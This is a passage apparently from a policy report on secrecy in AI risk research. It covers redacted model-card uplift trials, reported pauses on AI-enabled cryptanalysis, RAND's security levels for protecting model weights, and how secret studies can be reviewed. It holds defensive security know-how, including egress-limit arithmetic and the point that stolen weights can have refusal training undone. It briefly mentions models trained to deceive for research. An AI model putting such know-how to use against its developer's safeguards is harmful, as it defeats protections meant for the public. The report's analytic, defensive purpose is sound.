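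In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The task was again a stand-in, with a defensive problem in place of an attack. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team had the model, so nobody knows how well the same people would have done without it. The earlier uplift figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 came from comparing people with and without that model, but the human exercises in the newer card include no such comparison.

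A redacted card is more useful for comparing models from the same company than for judging absolute risk. For example, biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than its predecessor, Mythos 5. If Anthropic used the same methods each time, readers can learn something from that comparison without knowing the methods.

The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and was too optimistic until someone challenged it. These findings support Anthropic's decision on CB-2 without revealing any biology. They also suggest that the model is more dangerous when used by someone who can spot its mistakes, which is another reason not to rely only on trials with novices.

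Readers still have to trust the company when a decision is close. In June 2026 Anthropic said its decision that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Careful experts could disagree about such a case even after reading the full record. The independent reviewer that McCaslin and colleagues recommend would be most valuable in these cases.

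## AI research on breaking encryption

Tests of a model's ability in cryptography, the mathematics of codes, can uncover a danger nobody knew about, whereas tests for nuclear or biological risks start from dangers that experts already understand. If a company's model finds a weakness in a common encryption system, the discovery threatens bank transfers, private messages and government secrets. The researchers may have no security clearances and may have used only published mathematics and the company's own computers. Something similar happened in 2026.

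### Public-key encryption and its replacements

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In public-key encryption, each person has two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key can unscramble it, so two strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. A related technique, the digital signature, lets a phone check that a software update comes from its maker.

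Public-key encryption is secure only if nobody can work out a private key from the public one in a reasonable time. Mathematicians believe this holds for the systems in use but have never proved it. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might turn out to be good enough at mathematics to break these systems.

Until then the main worry had been quantum computers, since a large enough one would break the most common public-key systems. NIST's three main "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics from those systems, date from August 2024, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. Replacing the old systems takes years. An order described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives federal agencies until 2030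 or 2031, depending on the use, to convert their high-value systems. The earlier federal deadline was 2035.

### What the companies and agencies have confirmed

On 2 December, in the first official announcement, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly disclosed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not name the affected systems. It also told the operators of national security systems, which include those holding classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the move the same day.

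The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which then confirmed the discovery. This confirmation is the closest the public has to an independent check. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calling the discovery new and valid.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source and said they would keep their findings and methods private. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They are tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to stop models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, presumably because a rival could use the dates to estimate how much work catching up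 would take. They did not mention pausing their research.

### What the press reported

All the information about a pause comes from journalists citing unnamed people. According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

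On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs. Three days later The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

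A Reuters story of 6 December, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two sources who said that Google had also paused, in November. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of two of the new standards. If the October date is right, either the pause did not cover that research or Anthropic had finished it earlier.

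Reuters also reported that the NSA was weighing three measures. People in the AI industry would need a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. The NSA had shown the proposals to the companies. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, notes that Reuters could not establish several details, including whether the measures would be formal requirements, who would enforce them and how widely they would apply.

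### What a clearance rule would change

Under the proposed rule, the government would in effect decide which of a company's employees may see, or even look for, the company's own discoveries. The rule's legal basis is unclear, since the executive order on classification doesn't cover a company's privately funded findings. An NSA contract with a small team might bring that team's results under the order, but it would not obviously do the same for the results of a mathematician elsewhere in the company.

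The rule would also remove many of the people who do the work. Experts cited in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) expect that foreign staff, who are ineligible for clearances, would have to stop, even on research they had written themselves. Citizens could apply for clearances, but contractors wait about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. Wheatley cites estimates that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones, so a company that stopped work until its researchers had clearances could be delayed by more than twice its lead. It could avoid this delay by hiring people who already have clearances, but few of them are likely to be both cryptographers and experts on frontier models.

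### The argument for secrecy

Replacing encryption is slow. In a press release carried by Design & Reuse, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the NSA says that some devices check their built-in software with signatures that are difficult or impossible to update, so owners may have to buy new hardware. If an attacker learned of a weakness, those devices would stay exposed until their owners replaced them.

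Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work. AI companies largely handle their own security, and a spy could copy a partial result for a government to finish on its own computers. Stopping the research limits how much there is to steal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide how companies do this work and who sees it.

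How long the secrecy would need to last depends on what the encryption protects. Adversaries are already storing scrambled messages in the hope of reading them later. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple rule for this problem. Data are at risk if:

years to replace the system + years the data must stay private > years until someone can break the system

If a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption and must keep its records private for 10, a record it sends on the last day before the switch has to stay unreadable until 14 years from now. A digital signature on a software update only has to resist forgery until devices stop relying on it. Four years of secrecy would therefore protect the hospital's updates but not its records.

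### Goldwasser's argument for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician, received the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the theoretical foundations of cryptography. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing a weakness in a system people use and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies, but she objects to slowing the research itself.

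She gives two reasons. The first is that mathematical discoveries do not stay within one country or a few companies, so a pause by some researchers will not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. The second is that people trust an encryption system because many experts have openly tried to break it and failed, while a system nobody has attacked may have weaknesses nobody knows about.

A case from 2022 supports her second reason. SIKE was a candidate for the American post-quantum standards, and its underlying idea had been public for about a decade. That summer, two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium published a way to break it in about an hour on a single processor core. Because they published before governments had adopted SIKE, the main harm was some wasted work. If they had kept the attack secret, SIKE might have become a standard.

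The same reasoning applies to the systems that organizations are now hurrying to adopt. In its lattice papers, Anthropic tested the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. The method poses no practical threat to the standards, but the company said it was somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. If a pause covered such research, governments would be moving their secrets to new systems while some of the best-equipped testers had stopped looking for flaws in those systems.

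Goldwasser's first reason is harder to assess. An adversary may well find the same weakness, but a two-year delay would let many organisations finish replacing their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article in their joint statement, including her point that slowing legitimate research will not prevent similar discoveries, though both had reportedly already slowed their own. According to a source in Wheatley's account, Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated by the slowdown in private.

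Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, agrees with Goldwasser that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He also distrusts the NSA as the gatekeeper. The agency protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so if it learned of a weakness, it could have good reasons both to fix it and to use it.

### Confusion after the warnings

The warnings alarmed the public but gave little information. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, published only one short statement, which named no algorithms. As he understands it, the experts who know more have promised to keep quiet and could lose access to further information if they speak. Wheatley reports that Bitcoin, which relies on public-key signatures, lost more than 20% of its value. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge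 calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Some of the confusion worked against the NSA's advice. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers. Until the companies said three days later that the two were unrelated, a reader could have concluded that the agency was urging everyone to adopt the systems AI had just weakened. One more sentence on 2 December, saying that the new standards were unaffected, would have prevented this without helping an attacker.

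Partial disclosures also reveal more as they accumulate. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected public reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare. Prince confirmed that his company had been briefed, and he advised readers to assume the problem covered the two most widely used families of public-key encryption. This advice helps businesses decide what to replace first. It also gives rival researchers some idea of where to look, although these were the obvious places to start.

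### The dispute of the late 1970s

American officials have tried to restrain cryptographers before. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical system still widely used. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that published much of this research, warning that papers and conference talks might break export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. The MIT team stopped mailing out copies of its paper for several months while lawyers considered the matter. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two graduate students' work on their behalf to shield them from legal trouble.

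The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. At his agency's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members were mostly academics and included Hellman and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. The only dissenter was George Davida, who had received an invention secrecy order three years earlier. He thought that even voluntary review would harm the field and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

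Some researchers took part, and the NSA seldom objected to what they sent. In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed the restrictions, and Gilmore posted it online. Nobody was punished, and Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year. The case exposed a weakness in the arrangement, which is that a single reader who disagreed could end the secrecy. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

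The delays of the 1970s lasted months and stopped nothing important. RSA and related systems went on to protect online shopping and banking. The NSA's losses in foreign intelligence remain secret, so outsiders cannot fully assess the effects of publication. The comparison is also seriously limited because Diffie, Hellman and the MIT team had found new ways to protect messages, which helped the public directly when published. The discoveries of 2026 are weaknesses, and publishing them helps only people who can replace the vulnerable encryption in time.

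### Britain's secret discovery

Researchers at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ invented public-key encryption before the Americans did. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a practical method that was essentially RSA. Malcolm Williamson worked out the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's method in 1974. GCHQ told the NSA about the work but did not publish it.

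GCHQ's secrecy did little to slow outside researchers. Diffie and Hellman published their method about two years after Williamson found it at GCHQ, and RSA was invented about three and a half years after Cocks found a similar method there. Few academics worked on cryptography at the time, and neither outside team knew that GCHQ had already succeeded.

GCHQ gained very little from its head start because the method was too demanding for the computers of the day and the agency didn't use it. Others received the credit and the patents, and GCHQ didn't acknowledge the work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The mathematics had been in textbooks for years by then, so the last two decades of secrecy can only have protected the fact that GCHQ knew it.

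### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's standard for unclassified data. By 1974 IBM's designers and the NSA both knew about a powerful way of analysing ciphers that academics would later call differential cryptanalysis. IBM strengthened DES against it and, after discussions with the agency, kept both the method and the reasons for the cipher's design secret for years. The method worked against many other ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced America's advantage in codebreaking.

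Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published the method in 1990. They noticed that DES resisted it unusually well and that small changes to the design would have made the cipher much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the explanation in 1994.

The method stayed secret for about 16 years. During that time, DES protected its users against an attack they had never heard of, and the NSA could presumably use the method on less careful foreign designs. Other designers did not know to guard against it, and the Japanese cipher FEAL, from 1987, proved very vulnerable once the method was public. The secrecy also damaged trust. Critics saw that the NSA had influenced the design of DES and that nobody would explain it, so for years they suspected a hidden weakness. The unexplained part of the design had no such weakness, but the NSA had also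 pressed for a shorter key, which did make DES easier to break.

DES is the best precedent for the government's current approach because it shows that users can receive a repair without learning about the flaw. A bank can likewise install a post-quantum standard without knowing what is wrong with its old system. DES is a much weaker precedent for a pause in research, because IBM and the NSA could strengthen the cipher only because they had kept looking for ways to break it.

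### How much time secrecy might buy in 2026

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson's key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years |
| Cocks's version of RSA | 1973 | 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Ellis's idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

Gaps may typically be longer than these, because the table includes only secrets that came out, and agencies may hold older ones that nobody has rediscovered. Gaps may also be shorter now, because the inventors of the 1970s had no AI. Two companies separately found weaknesses within what they call "recent months". They haven't said whether these were the same weaknesses, but if they were, the gap between the first two discoveries was much shorter than any in the table.

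Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their encryption by the middle of 2027, so they need the weakness to stay secret for only about another half-year. Every gap in the table is longer than that. A federal agency that finishes at the end of 2030 needs about four years, which is longer than two of the four gaps. The hospital in the earlier example needs 14 years of secrecy for its records, and only differential cryptanalysis stayed secret that long. New encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied, so their privacy depends entirely on how long it takes someone else to find the weakness.

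## Research on protecting model weights from theft

A rival that wants a frontier model has to train a comparable one at great expense or steal a copy of the weights. This differs from breaking an encryption system, where a rival may be able to rediscover someone else's mathematics.

### Why stolen weights defeat a company's safeguards

Most safeguards work only while the company runs the model. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere escapes the company's filters and account bans. The thief can also undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, as people do with open-weight models.

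Stealing a model's weights also avoids the cost of training, which is most of the expense. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating about 750 words with a trained model cost less than half a cent. RAND identified at least one case in which a leading model of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

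Safety research adds to the risk from theft because it produces models that are more dangerous if stolen than the ones companies sell. Evaluators use helpful-only versions without safeguards, and other researchers train models to deceive in order to study deception. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, therefore recommends that companies strengthen protection for their riskiest internal models first.

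### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

Most later work uses the framework in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that contains those cost estimates. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number.

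| Level | Attacker | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with inside access and far fewer resources |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
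| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A system at security level 4 (SL4) can "likely" stop most standard state operations, while an SL5 system can only "plausibly" be claimed to stop most top-priority ones.

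A company can reach SL1 with ordinary commercial products and sensible settings. SL2 requires it to apply standard good practice everywhere and keep the weights only on servers. At SL3 it must also restrict who can access the weights, require those people to use software that hinders copying, and have two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when they are being used to serve customers. SL5 protection must also match what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

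The security levels (SLs) are based largely on interviews with about 30 experts, including six government information-security specialists. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The lower levels can therefore serve as a fairly dependable checklist, but the upper levels are closer to informed proposals.

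### Where companies stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is enough to protect against criminals and insiders but not against a determined state. The essay cites company documents and news reports and does not describe any inspection of the companies' systems.

Recent incidents give some reason to doubt even that estimate. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access. The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed information about the model, as well as another product's source code. The essay doesn't report that anyone took weights in these incidents. Using a model through someone else's access is also less serious than having a copy, because the company can revoke the access.

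Anthropic has published more than most about its plans. In the October version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. It aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by 1 July 2027. The public roadmap omits some material to protect intellectual property and avoid informing attackers. Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, receive the full version.

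Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also has a section on notable security controls. According to the essay, these include a list of approved programs and a limit on outgoing data. Both resemble SL4 measures, but Anthropic enforces the data limit in its network, while SL4 requires one built into hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but less public detail is available.

Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap. Since April 2026, its safety policy (first issued as Anthropic, 2023) has allowed the trust to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Such a review is a useful check on the company's reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about security than a skilled outside team's failed attempt to reach the weights.

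### What researchers can study openly

Much of the work on defences needs no secrecy, because a good defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. Anyone can study how to keep fewer copies of the weights, or how to require two people to approve a sensitive operation. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought companies could carry out most of the group's urgent recommendations within about a year, including reducing copies of the weights and access to them.

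Computers normally decrypt data to use them, which lets anyone who controls the machine read them. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even an administrator can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. In March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) still reported gaps in commercial AI chips, whose makers did not claim to protect against physical attack. Buyers have to ask for better protection years ahead, before the manufacturer finalizes the design.

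Public research is much less informative about the strongest attackers. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A researcher who counts published cases will therefore underestimate the threat, which may be one reason RAND's experts disagreed most about the top levels.

Information about compromised hardware is often secret as well. If an agency learned through a spy that a foreign state had tampered with a component, disclosing this could expose the spy and prompt that state to tamper with something else.

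The results of a realistic test of a named company's security are sensitive because a full report would show a thief where to break in. Most of this secrecy is voluntary, and the testers don't need a security clearance unless they use classified methods. The company could still publish who did the test, how long they had, what they could use and, after fixing any weaknesses, whether the testers reached the weights.

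### A limit on outgoing data

One defence uses the size of the weights. A question to a model and its answer take up very little space, while the weights of a large model fill terabytes. A company can therefore cap the amount of data that leaves the computers holding the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and the cap is 20 gigabytes a day:

days to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ daily limit = 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 days

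The company has those 100 days to notice the theft. If its monitoring has a 2% chance of catching the theft on any given day, the chance of catching it before the copy is complete is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Days to copy | Chance of catching the thief in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87% |
| The limit is 5 gigabytes a day | 400 | Over 99.9% |
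| The weights take up 500 gigabytes | 25 | 40% |
| Monitoring has a 0.5% chance each day | 100 | 39% |
| The limit is 600 gigabytes a day | 3.3 | 7% |

The calculation assumes that the limit covers every copy of the weights and every way of removing them, including carrying them out on a disk. It also assumes that a smaller or incomplete copy would not be enough for the thief, who must take all 2,000 gigabytes. It is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the thief can use the entire daily allowance, with none taken up by legitimate traffic.

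The detection figures are probably too optimistic because they are based on an independent chance of detection each day. Monitoring that misses a method on the first day may well miss it on the hundredth. Detection also helps only if somebody then cuts the connection. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap in hardware so that it still slows a thief nobody has noticed. A cap in software may fail if an intruder gains control of the machine that enforces it.

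RAND's experts debated such limits heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Who is right depends partly on what the model is for. Twenty gigabytes is more than three billion words of plain text, which is ample for a research team. But a public service that sends 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million people needs about 600 gigabytes a day, and a limit that high leaves little protection (see the last row of the table). Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output. They suggest reducing the output, for example by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before sending the answer.

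A data limit does not protect small secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to techniques for improving models, some of which fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. At the highest security levels, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on staff travel, remote work and communication. A company that adopted these rules would be much more like a government weapons laboratory, and researchers might not want to work there.

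### Work on SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit's project, was founded in March 2025 to make SL5, the highest security level, achievable. It aims to give American AI companies the option of SL5 and let them activate it within three to six months, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the task force's first draft standard, dated March 2026, with help from engineers at leading AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. They want the option to exist by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

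In one proposed design, a company trains and uses its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", more isolated parts of that network. Each enclave occupies one building, runs only approved code and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Staff must carry larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange data constantly.

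Thiergart and colleagues identify several places where a company may need the government:

- **Vetting staff.** A company can ask employees to fill in a form like the government's clearance questionnaire, but it can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Better checks might require classified contracts, shared government information or a new law.
- **Encryption equipment.** The NSA certifies devices to a higher standard than the commercial one in the draft, but only the government and its contractors can get them.
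- **Trusted chips.** A government programme vets some chip suppliers, and private companies can't use it unless they have a government contract.
- **Inspecting buildings.** The draft borrows the rules for government secure rooms but lets a company's own security chief certify them. Its authors ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

Some of this work may arrive too late. The draft is mainly meant for a company whose models can almost fully automate AI research, and Anthropic thinks its own systems could plausibly do this as early as 2027. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It also delayed the first phase of a project to test them, from May to September, to work on more immediate improvements. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would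 slow its staff, but did little on the matching physical security. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments in the near future.

Protecting a finished model is easier than protecting one in training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a company or agency could build an SL5 centre for running trained models today with proven technology. The design includes devices that let data travel in only one direction. It also has fixed software, few outside connections and little physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This conclusion departs less from RAND's 2024 judgment than it seems to, because a special-purpose centre avoids many of the demands of a commercial service. The centre is also still a design, and RAND recommends building a prototype next.

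### The exchange of threat intelligence

Intelligence agencies have information about foreign hackers that AI companies need, but can't share it with engineers who have no security clearance. The agencies, in turn, would need the companies' knowledge of their own systems to judge what a particular hacker could do.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first in importance, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Gekker and colleagues want the government to share classified intelligence with AI companies and to help pay for protection that no company could justify commercially.

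Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses these ties, and RAND put it through independent review. The conflict matters most for the recommendations on testing, auditing and standards, which could bring Irregular more business. It gives less reason to doubt the ranking for information sharing.

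Giving a few engineers security clearances would help, but they couldn't tell most of their colleagues what they had learned. Suppose an agency knows that a foreign state has compromised one kind of network device. A cleared engineer can order replacements, but the uncleared team that installs them may not know which other devices to distrust. The agency could instead issue an unclassified warning to stop using the device. The NNSA did something similar when it wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators for Anthropic, which allowed staff to act without seeing the classified information behind it. If the warning leaks, however, the foreign state learns that the agency has discovered the compromise.

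Companies also have reasons not to share details of their defences with the government. A detailed account would be valuable to a thief who stole it from the government. The NSA breaks into systems as well as protecting them, and a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in 2026, may not want to give the NSA a map of its network. Legal liability is another obstacle. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits a 2015 law with encouraging companies to share threat information by protecting them from liability, and urges Congress to renew it. CSIS also wants the government to designate leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more intelligence and faster help after an attack.

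These measures mainly address what companies could be sued for and what agencies may tell them. They would do less to persuade a company that an agency will use details of the company's systems only for defence.

### Partnerships with national laboratories

Working with a national laboratory gives a company access to people who understand state threats, but it can also create more places where attackers could steal the weights. RAND advises companies to keep the weights on as few systems as possible. When OpenAI delivered a model to Los Alamos, it created another copy to guard, although a classified network at a nuclear laboratory may well be safer than a company's own servers.

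CSIS is more concerned about the less protected systems around such networks. Laboratories and companies prepare data, train models and collaborate on unclassified systems and commercial clouds, and their security practices vary. The US government also plans an American Science Cloud to share scientific data among agencies, companies and universities. A thief who can't get into a laboratory could try to steal the same data from a partner with weaker security. CSIS recommends vetting members strictly and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

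Shared systems could also make an ordinary theft more dangerous. If a foreign agency broke into one to steal commercial AI secrets, American officials might think it was scouting nuclear weapons systems and respond more forcefully. CSIS notes that this prospect may deter some thieves. But it deters only those who know what the system is connected to, and an intruder may not learn that until after breaking in.

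## Review and replication of secret research

When a published result looks doubtful, other scientists can check it themselves. Secrecy prevents some kinds of checks, and which ones depends on what the researchers withhold.

### Three ways to check a study

The quickest check is to rerun the analysis on the original data, which catches mistakes in arithmetic and code. A second team can also repeat the study with new participants or new questions. That takes longer, but it can expose a chance result or a badly written test. The remaining check is an audit, in which somebody reads the plans and records and questions the staff. An auditor may discover that the team dropped inconvenient participants or changed its main measure after seeing the results, which the final data may not show.

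| What the team withholds | Can others rerun the analysis? | Can others repeat the study? | Can others audit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (questions, answers, individual scores) | No | Yes, with their own questions | Only the plan, not the records |
| Method (prompts, number of attempts, marking rules) | Not without the marking rules | Only roughly | No |
| Access to the model | Yes, from saved answers | No | Mostly |
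| Result | Yes, but they can't compare answers | Yes, but they can't compare answers | Only the conduct, not the conclusion |

When researchers withhold only their data, another team can still attempt a replication with its own questions, but readers can do little to check the original figures. Anthropic published the error rates of its nuclear classifier without the prompts, so outsiders could check whether the percentages were consistent with one another but not whether they were right. Outsiders could not audit the US government's unpublished testing framework because they had no standard to audit it against.

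Access to the model is a problem specific to AI research. Chemists can usually buy the chemicals they need to repeat an experiment, but only the developer can supply a closed model with its safeguards removed. Companies also retire old models, so a study that outsiders could once have repeated may become impossible to repeat within months, even if the team kept nothing secret.

### What a bare conclusion leaves out

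Suppose a government laboratory announces that a model gave "no significant uplift" on a secret task and releases nothing else. Readers don't know that the study had 20 people in each group, or that 30% of those without AI succeeded. How large would the model's effect have to be for a study of that size to detect it?

Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above it, or about 2.8 in all. With *n* people in each group and success rates of *p*₁ without AI and *p*₂ with it:

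smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

If 30% of people succeed without AI and 70% succeed with it, the standard error is √[(0.21 + 0.21) / 20], or 0.145. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives 0.41, close to the 0.40 gap between the two rates, so the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 40 percentage points or more. An exact test, which suits such small groups better, needs a difference closer to 50 points. If the model raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, which would be alarming for a weapons task, the study would miss the increase about three times in four.

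| People in each group | Smallest difference the study has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points |
| 50 | 27 points |
| 200 | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |

A reader who doesn't know the sample size can't tell which row applies. "No significant uplift" would accurately describe 6 successes out of 20 without AI and 8 out of 20 with it, but that result is almost worthless because the 95% confidence interval runs from −19 to +39 points. It would also accurately describe 300 successes out of 1,000 without AI and 310 out of 1,000 with it, which is reassuring because the interval runs only from −3 to +5 points.

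The sizes of the two groups and the number of successes in each are enough to tell these cases apart. These numbers contain no biology or physics, so a team willing to publish its conclusion has little security reason to withhold them. Readers of the small Los Alamos laboratory trial had these numbers and could see how little it proved.

### Review by a rival laboratory

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have long experience of checking work they can't publish. Since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, designers can no longer test their calculations by setting off a warhead, and they rely much more on one another's criticism. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that each of the three laboratories took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year. About half involved only the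 laboratory's own people.

Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other's work because they use separate computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. If their simulations give similar answers, each laboratory has more reason to believe its own, and if they don't, the two teams look for the cause. Since 2008, a team from each laboratory has also used its own methods to assess the other's weapons. The team reports privately to the director of the laboratory it assesses, and no funding depends on its findings, so both sides can be frank.

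An earlier competition to design a replacement warhead went less well. Each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting in front of Pentagon and NNSA officials. Both designs improved, but the National Academies found that the laboratories still resented how the government had handled the competition.

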